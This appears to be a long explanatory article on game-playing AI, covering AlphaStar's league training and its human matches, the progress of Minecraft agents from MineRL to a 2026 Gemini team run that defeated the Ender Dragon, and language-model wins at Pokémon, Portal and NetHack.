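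As in Go, an agent that learns only from the final result gives a good attack no credit if a later blunder loses the game. A new update rule called UPGO ignores everything from the blunder onward and credits the attack with the value network's estimate of the position just before the blunder. AlphaStar won 82 percent of games against a fixed set of opponents with UPGO and 73 percent without it.

During training, the value network received information about the opponent's side of the game, which let it judge much more accurately who was ahead. When Vinyals and colleagues removed this information, the win rate in the same kind of test fell from 82 to 22 percent. The policy network never had access to it, and AlphaStar does not need the value network in a match.

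### How the league chose opponents

The league consisted of 12 agents that kept learning and a growing set of "players", which were frozen copies of those agents saved during training. By the end there were almost 900 players.

An agent met these players more often if it had trouble beating them. If x is the agent's win rate against a certain player, that player gets the weight

(1 − x)^p

and the agent plays each opponent in proportion to its weight. Take p = 2 and three opponents, which the agent beats in 90, 50 and 20 percent of games. Their weights are 0.1² = 0.01, 0.5² = 0.25 and 0.8² = 0.64, which add up to 0.90. The agent therefore plays about 1 percent of its games against the first opponent, 28 percent against the second and 71 percent against the third. Fictitious self-play would give each of them a third, wasting many games on an opponent the agent already knows how to beat. A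 larger p shifts even more games to the hardest opponents.

This rule doesn't suit an agent that is still weak, because the agent would mostly lose to much stronger opponents. Such agents use the weight x(1 − x) instead, which is highest for an opponent they beat half the time. The same three opponents would then get 18, 50 and 32 percent of the games.

Each race had one *main agent*, and these three later played against people. A main agent had to be able to beat everyone. It played 35 percent of its games against the current main agents and 50 percent against opponents chosen from the whole collection using the formula. The remaining 15 percent were against earlier main agents that it could no longer beat and exploiters that had once found its weaknesses.

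There was also one *main exploiter* per race, trained only to beat the main agents. Once it won more than 70 percent of its games against all three, or reached a time limit, it saved a copy of itself and restarted from the imitation network to look for another weakness. It played a similar role to the adversary that Wang and colleagues later trained against KataGo, except that the main agents kept learning and could correct the weaknesses it found.

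The six *league exploiters*, two per race, looked for strategies that no player in the league could beat. Such a strategy could have obvious weaknesses, because no agent was training to exploit them. After saving a copy of itself, a league exploiter had a 25 percent chance of starting over.

In the short training runs, adding main exploiters raised the main agent's rating from 1,540 to 1,693, and adding league exploiters raised it to 1,824. The way opponents were chosen affected the agent's rating less than its ability to keep beating earlier versions of itself. With pure self-play, the agent reached 1,519, nearly as high as the 1,540 it reached with a half-and-half mix of self-play and the formula. But its win rate against whichever earlier version gave it the most trouble averaged 46 percent, compared with 71 percent for the mix. With fictitious self-play, the agent forgot little, averaging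 69 percent on the same measure, but it learned slowly and reached a rating of only 1,143.

Among the finished league's Protoss players, Vinyals and colleagues counted about 3 million cycles of three that included at least one exploiter, where each player beat the next at least 70 percent of the time. They found only about 200 cycles made up entirely of main agents, so the main agents had mostly improved instead of going in circles. The main agents also got better at beating 17 strategies that the researchers had kept out of their training, and the main exploiters became less successful over time. These results are good evidence that the main agents grew more robust, though later work on KataGo showed that a program can beat every known attacker and still lose to a new one.

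League training lasted 44 days and used 32 TPUs for each of the 12 agents, or 384 in all. Each agent had 16,000 games running at once. Once trained, each network could play on a single high-end consumer GPU.

### The matches with TLO and MaNa

An earlier version of AlphaStar had already beaten two professionals in December 2018. DeepMind's *AlphaStar* (2019), which announced these matches in January, describes a league that trained for 14 days with 16 TPUs per agent. This version could play only as Protoss, against Protoss, on one map. It first beat Dario "TLO" Wünsch, who normally played Zerg, 5–0. A week later it beat Grzegorz "MaNa" Komincz, one of the ten strongest Protoss players, 5–0. Each game was against a different agent from the league, so neither player could use what he had learned about one opponent against the next.

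The dispute that followed was about how AlphaStar saw and controlled the game. A human player has to move the camera to see other parts of the map. AlphaStar received details of all visible units on the map at once, and it gave commands directly instead of using a mouse, so it could not misclick. DeepMind pointed out that AlphaStar averaged about 280 actions per minute, compared with 390 for MaNa and 678 for TLO, and took 350 milliseconds on average to react. The company concluded that AlphaStar had won through better decisions, not through faster clicking or its view of the map.

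The averages were misleading. TLO's was so high partly because of how his keys repeated commands, which DeepMind acknowledged in a clarification five days later, and AlphaStar's bursts of effective actions were sometimes faster than either player's. A critic quoted by Boing Boing suspected that AlphaStar had learned needless clicking from replays of human games, and that DeepMind had needed a generous speed limit to allow for it.

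*The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* (Korzekwa, 2019) examines what the players used their actions for. In the second game against MaNa, AlphaStar peaked at 495 actions per minute over five seconds, and MaNa at 615. But MaNa reached his peak early in the game by switching back and forth between groups of his own units, which accomplished little, while AlphaStar reached its peak in battle, giving precise commands to individual units. In 15 games between professionals, Korzekwa found that players usually peaked at 200 to 350 actions per minute in combat, and no one clearly exceeded 450. AlphaStar reached nearly 500 in every game it won against MaNa.

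Korzekwa had to judge by eye which moments counted as combat, and admits to not being an expert player. Still, the gap is so wide that DeepMind's conclusion is hard to accept. AlphaStar could carry out a sensible plan and fight extremely well, but the games don't show that it out-thought MaNa.

MaNa won a further game, broadcast live in January, against a prototype that had to move a camera. He repeatedly threatened its base with a warp prism, a flying transport. According to a comment on the repost of *The unexpected difficulty of comparing AlphaStar to humans* on the forum LessWrong, the agent chased the transport with three units that cannot shoot at aircraft, when one unit of another type would have solved the problem. The loss might have come from the camera, the prototype's training time of only seven days, or a flaw that the earlier agents shared. Korzekwa thought the first two explanations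 more likely.

### The camera view and the action limit

For the final version, DeepMind addressed both complaints. AlphaStar now had to move a camera, and each move counted as an action. It received only the owner, type and position of enemy units outside the camera's view. It could take at most 22 actions in any five seconds (264 per minute), although the game's own counter can register one of these actions as up to three. In matches, about 110 milliseconds passed between an observation and the resulting action. The network also chose in advance when to make its next observation, on average 370 milliseconds later, so it could be slow to react to unexpected events.

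In online games, the final AlphaStar averaged slightly more effective actions per minute than human players, for example 183 against 174 as Terran. Its fastest bursts were slower than humans', with a maximum of 571 against 873.

AlphaStar could still select any set of its units anywhere on the map, which people can do only for groups they have assigned to a key. It also still received exact numbers. In Rock Paper Shotgun's *I spoke to Google about their AI that can play at StarCraft*, TLO said AlphaStar might be able to work out that it had the advantage in a battle of 32 units against 31, but he considered such cases marginal. He judged the new conditions fair, but by then he was working with DeepMind and was an author of the paper, so his verdict was not independent.

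The limits seem to have improved AlphaStar's play by making its strategies more varied. TLO found the earlier version "a little bit degenerate", because it often relied on one type of unit and one perfectly executed attack, and he saw more varied strategies soon after the limits came in. In the short training runs, AlphaStar's rating was 1,540 with the normal limit and 1,392 with no limit. Vinyals and colleagues suggest that a faster agent spends more of its training on refining its control of units and less on learning different strategies. Halving the limit lowered the rating by only 4 points, so the final version did not depend on acting at the maximum speed allowed.

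### Results on the European ladder

In July 2019 Blizzard began letting players on its European server volunteer for games in which they might meet AlphaStar. AlphaStar played under anonymous accounts, and the server matched it with opponents of similar strength, as it would a person. DeepMind tested each race's network in 30 games after imitation, 60 after 27 days in the league, and 30 after the full 44 days, for a total of 360 games across the three races. The table gives the results after imitation and after 44 days.

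| Race | Rating after imitation | Final rating | Wins in final test | Ranked players surpassed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protoss | 3,607 | 6,275 | 25 of 30 | 99.93% |
| Terran | 3,947 | 6,048 | 18 of 30 | 99.86% |
| Zerg | 3,544 | 5,835 | 18 of 30 | 99.76% |

All three final ratings were at Grandmaster level. The 18 wins in 30 games came against opponents who were already among the best on the server. The server had about 90,000 ranked players, so the percentages mean that roughly 60 people were rated above the Protoss network and about 220 above the Zerg network.

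The test covered four maps. Blizzard had changed the selection a few weeks earlier, and DeepMind used only the maps AlphaStar had already trained on rather than retrain it. AlphaStar's anonymity failed for a time. After 50 games in the second stage, players noticed three accounts that had played exactly the same number of games over a similar period, according to Scientific American's *AI Beats Top Human Players at Strategy Game StarCraft II*. Some also saw from replays that their opponent never assigned units to keys, which Korzekwa describes as unheard of among strong players. DeepMind ended that stage early and spread the final games over several accounts.

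Anonymity made the ratings more reliable, because people played as they would against anyone else. It also kept them from preparing for AlphaStar or trying the same trick on it repeatedly. Vinyals and colleagues acknowledge that the test does not directly measure how easily someone could exploit AlphaStar over many games.

### Weaknesses that players found

Several players noticed that AlphaStar adapted poorly. Raza Sekha, one of Britain's top three professionals, told the BBC about a game in which AlphaStar didn't adjust to an opponent's all-aircraft army and lost. Joshua Hayward, the top British player, thought it often made inefficient decisions but executed them very well and could do many things at once. TLO saw it destroy its own units with a weapon that damages everything in an area.

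Some of AlphaStar's errors would embarrass a beginner. In one game from the second stage, it boxed in its newly built units with its own factories. Terran buildings can lift off and move, but AlphaStar demolished one and immediately started rebuilding it in the same place, before the units could get out. *AlphaStar impressive for RL progress not for AGI progress*, a discussion on LessWrong, describes this example and treats such errors as a sign that AlphaStar did not understand what its buildings were for. A simpler explanation may be that the replays contain few games in which an expert gets into this situation, and that the league did not punish the error often enough to correct it, despite months of practice against specialized exploiters.

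AlphaStar's results in later exhibition games were mixed. According to the same discussion, the newest version beat Serral, the 2018 world champion, 4–1, though two of the wins were narrow. In the game it lost, AlphaStar kept building units suited to stopping an early attack long after Serral had moved on to stronger ones. At the same event, a streamer who had not warmed up and was not using his own equipment won 7 of 10 games against it. By the end, he seemed to have worked out how to beat it, an opportunity that the ladder test did not give players because it left out this kind of repeated play.

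AlphaStar also had less influence on human play than the Go programs did. It tended to build more workers than its bases needed, apparently to keep mining at full capacity after a raid. Players discussed the idea at length in 2019. Two years later, after about a thousand games had been played in a leading professional tournament, a participant in the LessWrong discussion could not find a professional who had adopted it for that purpose.

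Dave Churchill, an AI researcher at Memorial University of Newfoundland, called AlphaStar the strongest StarCraft program so far but told Scientific American that the game was "nowhere near being 'solved'". DeepMind considered its goal met. Silver told the BBC that the lab might stop there rather than try to match the very best players.

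## Minecraft agents from trained players to general models, 2019 to September 2026

In 2019, the year AlphaStar reached Grandmaster, entrants in the MineRL research competition tried to build programs that could learn to mine a diamond in Minecraft. None succeeded, and mining a diamond is only an early stage on the way to the Ender Dragon. The first reported dragon kill by an AI agent came in September 2026, and that agent used a general language model instead of a network trained to play the game.

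In between, researchers followed two approaches. Some trained networks to play Minecraft, usually from the screen, while others had language models plan the game and write programs to play it. The trained networks generally had the harder interface and the language models had more help from people, so how far each got in the game is, by itself, a poor way to compare them.

### Why the methods from Go and StarCraft fell short

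When a program plays Go or StarCraft against itself, one side nearly always wins, so the program can learn from the result even if both sides play terribly. But a program that acts at random in Minecraft usually achieves nothing worth rewarding. Breaking one block of wood by hand takes about three seconds, and the game discards the progress if the player lets go of the button. At 20 actions per second, the program has to choose "attack" about 60 times in a row. If it chooses "attack" half the time, it succeeds in about one of every 10^18 attempts.

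The long chain of steps makes this worse. Suppose the path to a diamond has 12 steps, and a program has a one-in-ten chance of completing each step by chance once it has completed the one before. It would complete all 12 in one game out of a trillion. Rewarding each step lets the program search for them one at a time, with a one-in-ten chance at each, but people then have to know the steps and list them in advance.

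Delay is a separate problem. Reinforcement learning programs usually count a distant reward for less than an immediate one. They multiply it by

γ^t

where t is the number of actions until the reward arrives and γ is a number slightly below 1. With γ = 0.997, a reward one second away keeps 94 percent of its value, and a reward one minute away keeps 3 percent. Even the 20 minutes that a fast expert needs to find a diamond come to 24,000 actions. Over that distance the reward shrinks to about 5 × 10^-32 of its value, which is far too small to learn from directly.

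A program can't get around these problems by memorizing a route, because every Minecraft world is new. AlphaStar, by contrast, had practiced on the maps used in its test. Imitating people would help a program get started on the chain, as it did in StarCraft, but Minecraft had no archive like Blizzard's 971,000 replays. There were plenty of online videos of people playing, but they didn't record which keys the players pressed.

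### Networks trained to play

MineRL's organizers, led by researchers at Carnegie Mellon University, recorded people playing and released about 60 million frames with the players' actions. *The MineRL 2019 Competition on Sample Efficient Reinforcement Learning using Human Priors* (Guss, Codel and colleagues, 2019) let a program train on these recordings and on 8 million steps of its own practice, less than five days of play, and required the training to finish within four days on one machine. The program received a small image and a list of what it was carrying, and it could craft an item with a single command.

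Rewards rose from 1 point for the first log to 1,024 for a diamond. The winning program averaged about 62 points, roughly what a player has earned by the time they make a stone pickaxe. The programs were allowed so little practice that the result is weak evidence of what a project of AlphaStar's size could have done.

In *Video PreTraining* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), OpenAI's researchers described a way to use ordinary videos. They paid contractors to play for about 2,000 hours while software recorded the screen, the keys and the mouse. They then trained a network on these recordings to infer each action from the frames before and after it. This is easier than predicting what a player will do next, because the later frames show the result. If the inventory is closed in one frame and open in the next, the player must have pressed the key that opens it. The network identified about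 91 percent of key presses correctly.

Baker and colleagues used this network to label about 70,000 hours of online video with actions, and then trained a policy network, known as VPT, to imitate those actions. VPT played from the screen image using a keyboard and mouse, as people do. Through imitation, it learned to chop wood and make a crafting table. The researchers then let it practice in ten-minute games, with rewards for each item on the way to a diamond pickaxe. After this practice, it made the pickaxe within ten minutes in 2.5 percent of games, while skilled people usually need more than 20 minutes.

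The same practice starting from random parameters earned almost no reward. As with AlphaStar, the researchers also had to penalize the network for moving away from its imitation of human play. Without the penalty, the network forgot skills while practicing the early steps that it would need for later ones.

DreamerV3 found diamonds without using recordings of human play. *Mastering diverse control tasks through world models* (Hafner, Pasukonis and colleagues, 2025), which first circulated in 2023, describes the method. The program learns a world model, a network that predicts the outcome and reward of each action. MuZero used such predictions to search during a game, while DreamerV3 uses them for training. Starting from a situation it has encountered in the game, it uses the world model to predict about 15 steps ahead, then adjusts its policy network toward actions that had good predicted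 results.

Fifteen steps are less than a second of play, so the program also needs a value network. In Minecraft this network estimates future rewards, since there is no opponent to beat. In simplified form, the program scores a predicted sequence as

R = r₁ + γ · r₂ + … + γ¹⁴ · r₁₅ + γ¹⁵ · v

where each r is the predicted reward at one step and v is the value network's estimate for the situation at the end. Suppose the sequence contains no reward and v is 0.5. With γ = 0.997, R is 0.956 × 0.5, or about 0.48. The value network then learns to give the starting situation a value near 0.48, and sequences that end there get a higher score in turn. Over many updates, the value of an iron pickaxe spreads backward to situations thousands of steps before it.

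DreamerV3 still got considerable help with the problems described above. It received a reward for each of 12 milestones on the way to a diamond, and it could craft items with single commands. Blocks also broke faster than in the normal game, so it didn't have to hold the button down for long. Each training run lasted 100 million steps, or about 58 days of game time. DreamerV3 found at least one diamond in every run, but rarely in any single game.

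Its successor, Dreamer 4, learned without practicing in the game. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (Hafner, Yan and Lillicrap, 2025) describes its training on about 2,500 hours of contractors' play that OpenAI had released. Dreamer 4 learned a world model from the recordings, imitated the players, and then improved by practicing inside the world model. It played Minecraft itself only in the test, using the screen, keyboard and mouse. This method would be useful for robots, which can break things while they practice.

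Dreamer 4 played 1,000 hour-long test games. It made a stone pickaxe in over 90 percent of them and an iron pickaxe in 29 percent, but found a diamond in only 0.7 percent. That is about one in 40 of the games in which it made an iron pickaxe, the tool needed to mine diamonds. Dreamer 4 has nothing like a written plan, and diamonds lie deep underground, where a player can dig for a long time without any sign of progress.

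DeepMind combined game training with a general model in *SIMA 2* (SIMA Team, 2025). The researchers started from a Gemini model and trained it on recordings of people following instructions in many 3D games. The agent looks at the screen, uses a keyboard and mouse, and takes instructions in ordinary language. Faldor and colleagues point out that the SIMA researchers also tested it on Minecraft tasks held out of training. These tasks were much shorter than a full game, so we can't tell from them whether SIMA 2 could follow a plan as far as the dragon.

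| System | Training data | Interface | Furthest step |
|---|---|---|---|
| MineRL entries, 2019 | 60 million frames of human play, 8 million steps of practice | Small image, inventory list, single commands for crafting | No diamond; the winner's average score was about that of a stone pickaxe |
| VPT, 2022 | 2,000 hours from contractors, 70,000 hours of online video, then practice | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Diamond pickaxe in 2.5% of ten-minute games |
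| DreamerV3, 2023 | 100 million steps of practice | Small image, inventory list, single commands for crafting | Diamond in every training run, but in few games |
| Dreamer 4, 2025 | 2,500 hours of human play | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Diamond in 0.7% of one-hour games |
| SIMA 2, 2025 | Human play with instructions in many games | Screen, keyboard and mouse | Short instructed tasks |

None of these programs came close to defeating the dragon, which *MineDojo* had named as a distant goal in 2022. *MineDojo* argued that an agent would need the knowledge people share about the game. It collected about 730,000 YouTube videos, 7,000 wiki pages and 340,000 Reddit posts, and trained a network to score how well a short gameplay clip matched a description such as "shear a sheep". The score could serve as a reward, so nobody had to program a separate one for each task.

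This worked for short tasks involving animals and monsters. But it used the knowledge only to judge play, even though the wiki pages also give step-by-step instructions for reaching the dragon. A language model that has read such pages can write down the plan before it starts playing.

### Voyager and its skill library

*Voyager* (Wang, Xie and colleagues, 2023) had OpenAI's GPT-4 play Minecraft by writing programs for Mineflayer. The system saved what it learned as code instead of changing GPT-4's parameters.

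Voyager worked in a loop that began with a curriculum step, in which GPT-4 proposed a next task that seemed manageable based on the player's inventory, surroundings, and lists of completed and failed tasks. For a player with a wooden pickaxe, that might be mining stone. GPT-4 then wrote a JavaScript program for the task in response to a separate prompt, which included up to five programs from earlier tasks that looked relevant.

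The harness ran the program and returned either an error or the results, such as a message that the player was seven iron ingots short. GPT-4 once tried to craft an "acacia axe", learned from the error that no such item exists, and changed the program to make a wooden axe. In a separate request, GPT-4 checked whether the task was complete and, if it wasn't, suggested what to fix. After four failed rounds, Voyager moved on to a different task. When a program worked, Voyager saved it with a short description in a skill library, where later programs could call it.

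In 160 rounds, Voyager obtained 63 different items, 3.3 times as many as earlier methods tested in the same setting. It made iron tools in all three of its runs and a diamond tool in one. Choosing tasks at random instead of by curriculum cut the number of items by 93 percent, and leaving out the success check cut it by 73 percent. In a new world, Voyager needed an average of 19 rounds to make a diamond pickaxe with the library and 36 without it.

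Much of this success was due to the researchers, who designed the loop, wrote detailed instructions for every request, and supplied functions for exploring until the player found something, mining a given block, smelting ore and killing monsters. GPT-4 could therefore write one line to mine three logs, while VPT had to find each tree on the screen, walk up to it and hold down a mouse button. Voyager's single diamond tool shows that a general model can decide what to do next and write short programs to do it, but is weaker evidence that the model could have succeeded without the ready-made functions.

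Agents with more help obtained diamonds much more often. In *Ghost in the Minecraft* (Zhu, Chen and colleagues, 2023), a language model broke a goal into smaller ones, looked up Minecraft knowledge in text, and chose from actions that people had defined. It obtained a diamond in 67.5 percent of games, nearly 100 times Dreamer 4's rate, but scripts handled the movements that Dreamer 4 had to make with its mouse. According to Faldor and colleagues, the long tasks in this line of research still mostly ended with diamond tools.

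### General models finish long games

Knowing a game's rules did not make early language models good at playing it. *BALROG* (Paglieri, Cupiał and colleagues, 2024) tested models on a set of games, including the dungeon game NetHack, and found that the models had extensive knowledge but still struggled in complex, changing environments.

In May 2025, Gemini 2.5 Pro finished Pokémon Blue, a role-playing game that takes most people a few dozen hours. Joel Zhang, an engineer outside Google, built the harness, which read information directly from the game's memory and kept a text map of the places the player had visited. For mazes and boulder puzzles, the model could call on other copies of Gemini that Zhang had given special instructions. The first run took 813 hours, according to Google's technical report *Gemini 2.5* (2025), and Zhang was still changing the harness during that run. A second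 run, with the harness left unchanged, took about half as long.

Pokémon suits a slow but persistent player. The game waits for the next button press, and a player who loses a battle only loses some money and has to walk back, so the model could make a very large number of mistakes and still continue. In later runs of other Pokémon games, Zhang left more of the harness to Gemini and let it write its own tools.

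By September 2026, people were finishing games with much simpler harnesses. An enthusiast known as CozyBlaze had OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra play Portal, a 3D puzzle game in which the player moves through linked holes in walls and floors. Notebookcheck reports that Astra had no walkthrough and no scripted help. The harness was just a connection for pressing buttons and a modified tool that froze the game while Astra was thinking. OODA Loop's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra model autonomously completes Portal in 24 hours* reports 3,336 tool calls, which would have cost $571.18 at list prices.

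Some of Portal's puzzles depend on timing, and a person has to solve them while the game keeps running. For Astra, the game was frozen during planning, so it had unlimited time to study each moment before carrying out a prepared sequence of moves. Its win therefore shows that it could solve the puzzles and control the character in three dimensions, but not that it could do so at human speed.

Astra had more trouble in Minecraft. Tom's Hardware's *'Defeated' GPT-6 Astra model spent several hours just farming potatoes* covers a 141-hour test in which it got further than any other AI system. After a monster called a creeper blew up its character, Astra farmed potatoes for several hours. Growing food is sensible in Minecraft, but it does little to bring the player closer to the dragon.

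### GPT-6 Astra's NetHack win

NetHack leaves much less room for setbacks than Pokémon or Minecraft, where an agent can lose many times and carry on in the same game. The player explores a dungeon drawn in text characters and has to bring an amulet back from the bottom floor. *Beating the frontier on NetHack* (Ryan, Khan and Wilson, 2026) explains that the player must then cross several further planes and offer the amulet at the altar of the right god. Players call this "ascending". A single fatal mistake ends the run, even after tens of thousands of turns, and the next attempt starts with a new character in a new dungeon.

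GPT-6 Astra won a game of NetHack on September 21, 2026, after 37,140 turns. It played a dwarven Valkyrie named CodexDelver on Hardfought, a public server that records each game. As far as Kenny could determine in *An LLM Beat NetHack* (2026), this was the first recorded win by an agent based on a language model. It was Astra's third attempt, and the first had come close.

Kenny had been trying to get language models to play NetHack since at least January, and was convinced then that a model would win only with a carefully handmade harness that gave it the right information at the right moment. For the September runs, Astra wrote the harness itself. Kenny didn't write any code or read Astra's.

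The harness that Astra built shared some parts with the ones people had been building. It passed on the text of the game's screen with some added structure, and it let Astra send several commands at once without blindly repeating a key. Helper programs handled tedious work. Astra also kept notes in files, so it didn't have to keep the whole history of the game in one conversation. If the model learns on turn 2,000 that a corridor is dangerous, it may need that information again on turn 30,000, long after the original message has dropped out of its context.

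Astra also had access to NetHack's source code, and Kenny describes the run as "open book". The source contains the exact rules, including many that the game never explains. Human players read it too, and Ryan and colleagues call this "practically a rite of passage" for enthusiasts. But the source doesn't show where the monsters and stairs are in a particular dungeon, so Astra still had to explore and survive. The win shows that a model can apply detailed knowledge over a very long game, but it isn't evidence that Astra worked out NetHack's rules by playing.

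Programs written specifically to play NetHack had won the game before. Ryan and colleagues count two such wins by 2020, both in an earlier version of the game. One of these programs, SWAGGINZZZ, won in 2019 by predicting the game's random numbers, a trick the developers soon blocked. Astra, by contrast, is a general model that wrote its own tools for the game.

Ryan and colleagues are not very impressed by any of these wins, including Astra's, and describe them as narrow escapes that depended on lucky dungeons and on characters suited to beginners. The Valkyrie is one of the easiest characters to win with, and one success in three attempts is weak evidence of how often Astra would win. But Ryan and colleagues work for Antithesis, a software testing company, and were presenting their own NetHack system, which finds a way to win within five minutes in nearly 80 percent of dungeons. That system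 searches through many possible ways a game could go until it finds one that wins, whereas Astra could not undo its moves.

### Two dragon kills before DeepMind's

Six days before the NetHack win, an agent had defeated the Ender Dragon. Its software is in a public code repository, *Mine AI MCP* (AI Bengineering, 2026), and the developers have also published a dataset from their attempts. Faldor and colleagues describe a single Claude Opus 5 agent that played on Normal difficulty with 37 high-level Minecraft tools. Each tool carries out a whole activity in response to one request, so the model can choose the next activity without writing code for it. This made the agent more like Voyager, which had ready-made functions, than like Astra in NetHack.

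The other project is *Astra and JEV Minecraft agent* (Malde, 2026), in a repository created on September 20. It combines a planner, which decides what to do, with another model that selects the actions. The agent played a fixed "seed", the number from which Minecraft generates a world. Speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible, use this seed because its landscape allows a quick run. Anyone who plays it can learn in advance where everything is.

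Malde also set the game to Peaceful difficulty, which makes the journey much safer by removing nearly all the monsters that attack players. But this normally blocks the way to the End, because without blazes there is no powder to make Eyes of Ender. In a very small number of worlds, the stronghold's portal already has all its eyes, and a chosen seed could generate such a world. Whatever route the agent took, its task was very different from the usual one of surviving in an unknown world and collecting the eyes.

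The table compares what people supplied in the runs described here. It leaves out the models' own knowledge of the games, which was extensive in every case.

| Run | Result | What people supplied |
|---|---|---|
| Voyager with GPT-4, 2023 | Diamond tool in one of three runs | The loop, the instructions and functions for common activities |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, 2025 | Finished Pokémon Blue | Data from the game's memory, a map, special helpers for mazes and puzzles |
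| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Finished Portal | A way to press buttons and a tool that froze the game |
| GPT-6 Astra, September 2026 | Won NetHack | Access to the game and its source code |
| Claude Opus 5, September 2026 | Killed the Ender Dragon on Normal | 37 high-level tools |
| Malde's agent, September 2026 | Killed the Ender Dragon on Peaceful | A planner combined with an action model, and a known world |

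These two projects limit what DeepMind can mean by "first". Faldor and colleagues cite both and say that, to their knowledge, their October run was the first time AI agents completed Minecraft autonomously from start to finish, using only the standard Mineflayer library. They add that it involved no "pre-scouted seeds or other game-specific tools written by humans". The Claude agent had 37 tools and Malde's used a fixed seed, so neither meets that description.

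DeepMind's claim to be first depends on how little its researchers gave the agents to play with. Without those conditions, the Claude agent was first by several weeks. It also played alone and on a harder setting than DeepMind's four agents, which played on Easy, where monsters do less damage and hunger can't kill a player.

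## The Gemini 4 Argon run of October 2026

DeepMind's claim rests on how little its researchers gave the agents. Faldor and colleagues used Minecraft Java Edition 1.20.4 on a standard server in survival mode, the ordinary mode, in which players gather their own materials and can die. The server generated a random world, with cheat commands disabled. The researchers could watch on a live dashboard and stop the run at any time, but they gave the agents no input between the first program and the dragon's defeat.

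### What the agents received

Each of the four players was a copy of the same coding agent, running Argon on its own cloud machine. The agent comes with tools for software work: a code workspace with version control, a command line, a file editor and web search. It also has a lasting memory, with a private part and a part the whole team can read. None of these tools were made for Minecraft. Because a model can take in only so much text at once, the agent condenses the record of its work when it gets too long. The agents had instructions to save in memory anything that had to survive this, such as unfinished work and next steps.

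For the game, DeepMind added Mineflayer and its documentation, the pathfinding plugin, and a small command-line program for sending code to the server. The only instructions about the game were a one-paragraph objective and a short note saying that the agents were a team of four. The objective made defeating the Ender Dragon the only criterion, allowed any means within the rules of survival mode, and left the players to "decide how to share the work". A separate description of the environment explained how to run code, how the chat worked and where to find the server's log, but contained no strategy.

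The agents' other instructions were the same in every environment. They were to look before acting, check the result afterwards, test new tools on short tasks before relying on them, and record lessons so that no one had to solve the same problem twice. They were also to report honestly and not exploit flaws in the environment. This general advice probably helped a good deal. It was part of the reason the agents wrote reusable tools and kept shared notes, although they chose the contents themselves.

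DeepMind did not provide a route to the dragon, assigned roles, a list of intermediate goals, or a library of skills like the mining and smelting functions that Voyager's designers supplied. It also seems to have left out nearly all the add-ons that Mineflayer's users have written. PrismarineJS's *Mineflayer*, the library's introduction, recommends 16 of them, including add-ons that fight, eat, choose armor, aim a bow, and break the kind of crystal that protects the dragon. Faldor and colleagues mention loading only the one for pathfinding.

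### One turn of play

In each turn, an agent writes a JavaScript program, runs it in the game and reads the text that comes back, which includes any chat messages from teammates. The command-line client sends the program to the agent's bot, the Mineflayer process that controls one player. The bot runs the program as the body of an asynchronous function, so the program can wait for a slow action such as digging to finish before it continues. The function receives an object called "bot", which it uses to read the state of the world and control the player.

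A program could not write files or start other processes on the server, but it could leave values and functions in the bot's memory for later programs to use, which turned out to be important.

According to the published figures, the players ran an average of 696 programs each in 27 hours and 14 minutes, or one every 2 minutes and 21 seconds. Each player had a program running about 40 percent of the time, so an average turn consisted of about 56 seconds of action and 85 seconds of reading, thinking and writing. The median program took 33.5 seconds, so a minority ran much longer than the rest. Minecraft kept running during those 85 seconds, whereas Portal had paused for GPT-6 Astra. Unless an earlier program had left something running in the background, the character stood still while monsters moved around it.

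### What Mineflayer reveals and automates

Mineflayer gives a program far better information than a person gets from the screen. Its reference manual describes a function that takes a block type and a maximum distance and returns the coordinates of matching blocks, nearest first. The function finds blocks even behind solid rock. According to PrismarineJS, a search takes milliseconds. A separate function checks whether the player can see a given block, but a program does not have to call it.

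This makes a big difference to how hard some steps are. Dreamer 4, which played from the screen, seldom found a diamond even after making an iron pickaxe. A Mineflayer program can look up the nearest diamond ore. The search covers only the part of the world that the server has sent to the player, so the agent may still have to travel, but it doesn't have to dig blindly.

Programs can also list every nearby creature with its position, read a boss's remaining health as a fraction, and calculate how much damage an explosion would do at a given spot. Faldor and colleagues add that the agents could read the dragon's internal state, including the number of its current behavior phase, which the game never shows to players.

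Mineflayer has separate commands for digging a block, crafting an item, placing a block, putting on armor and hitting a creature. It handles how long to keep hitting a block, which VPT had to learn. It also respawns a dead player automatically unless someone turns that off.

Walking is the job of the plugin, *Mineflayer-pathfinder*, which uses a standard search method called A* (pronounced "A star"). A* builds up possible routes step by step and always extends the one that reaches a point n with the lowest value of

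f(n) = g(n) + h(n)

where g is the cost of the route so far and h is an estimate of the cost still to come. Suppose one route has cost 4 and has at least 6 to go, while another has cost 3 and has at least 9 to go. Their values are 10 and 12, so A* extends the first, although it has cost more up to now. The estimate must never be higher than the true remaining cost, or the search might discard the best route.

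By default, the plugin can dig through blocks, place them, build a pillar under the player, jump over gaps, swim, and drop up to four blocks. It calculates a new route when the terrain changes. Its route planning is the closest thing in the Minecraft run to AlphaGo's search, but people wrote it, and it only plans how to reach a place the agent has already chosen.

### From bare hands to the End

The table shows when the team first reached the main steps.

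| Step | Time into the run |
|---|---|
| Stone tools | 0h06 |
| Iron tools and a bucket | 0h14 |
| Flint and steel | 1h04 |
| Nether portal | 1h42 |
| Nether fortress | 2h57 |
| Ender pearls | 3h06 |
| Blaze rods | 4h17 |
| Eyes of Ender | 10h43 |
| Stronghold, with the portal to the End lit | 13h17 |
| The End | 13h33 |
| All ten crystals destroyed | 26h34 |
| Ender Dragon defeated | 27h14 |

Progress was uneven. Starting from nothing, the team took 4 hours and 17 minutes to get blaze rods. Two later stretches, from the rods to the Eyes of Ender and from entering the End to destroying the last crystal, together took 19 and a half hours, or 71 percent of the run.

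The agents played under the names janesick, gyldenia, auratian and bulicame. Ten minutes in, janesick proposed in the chat how to divide the work. Within a minute auratian had posted a different plan, and gyldenia replied "Copy that!". After that, gyldenia scouted for supplies such as food and flint, bulicame mined for diamonds, janesick did the smelting and toolmaking, and auratian prepared the Nether portal. Water turns lava into obsidian, which the portal required, and a village near the starting point happened to contain 55 blocks of lava. Two seconds after janesick placed the last block, auratian lit the portal.

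In the Nether the team split up again. While janesick found a fortress and the device inside it that keeps producing blazes, the other three hunted Endermen, creatures that drop pearls. When a player looks at an Enderman, it teleports toward them and attacks. But it is nearly three blocks tall, so it can't fit under a ceiling two blocks high. The agents built low shelters and attacked from inside as the Endermen approached. After five and a half hours of play, they had stored 15 pearls in a shared chest.

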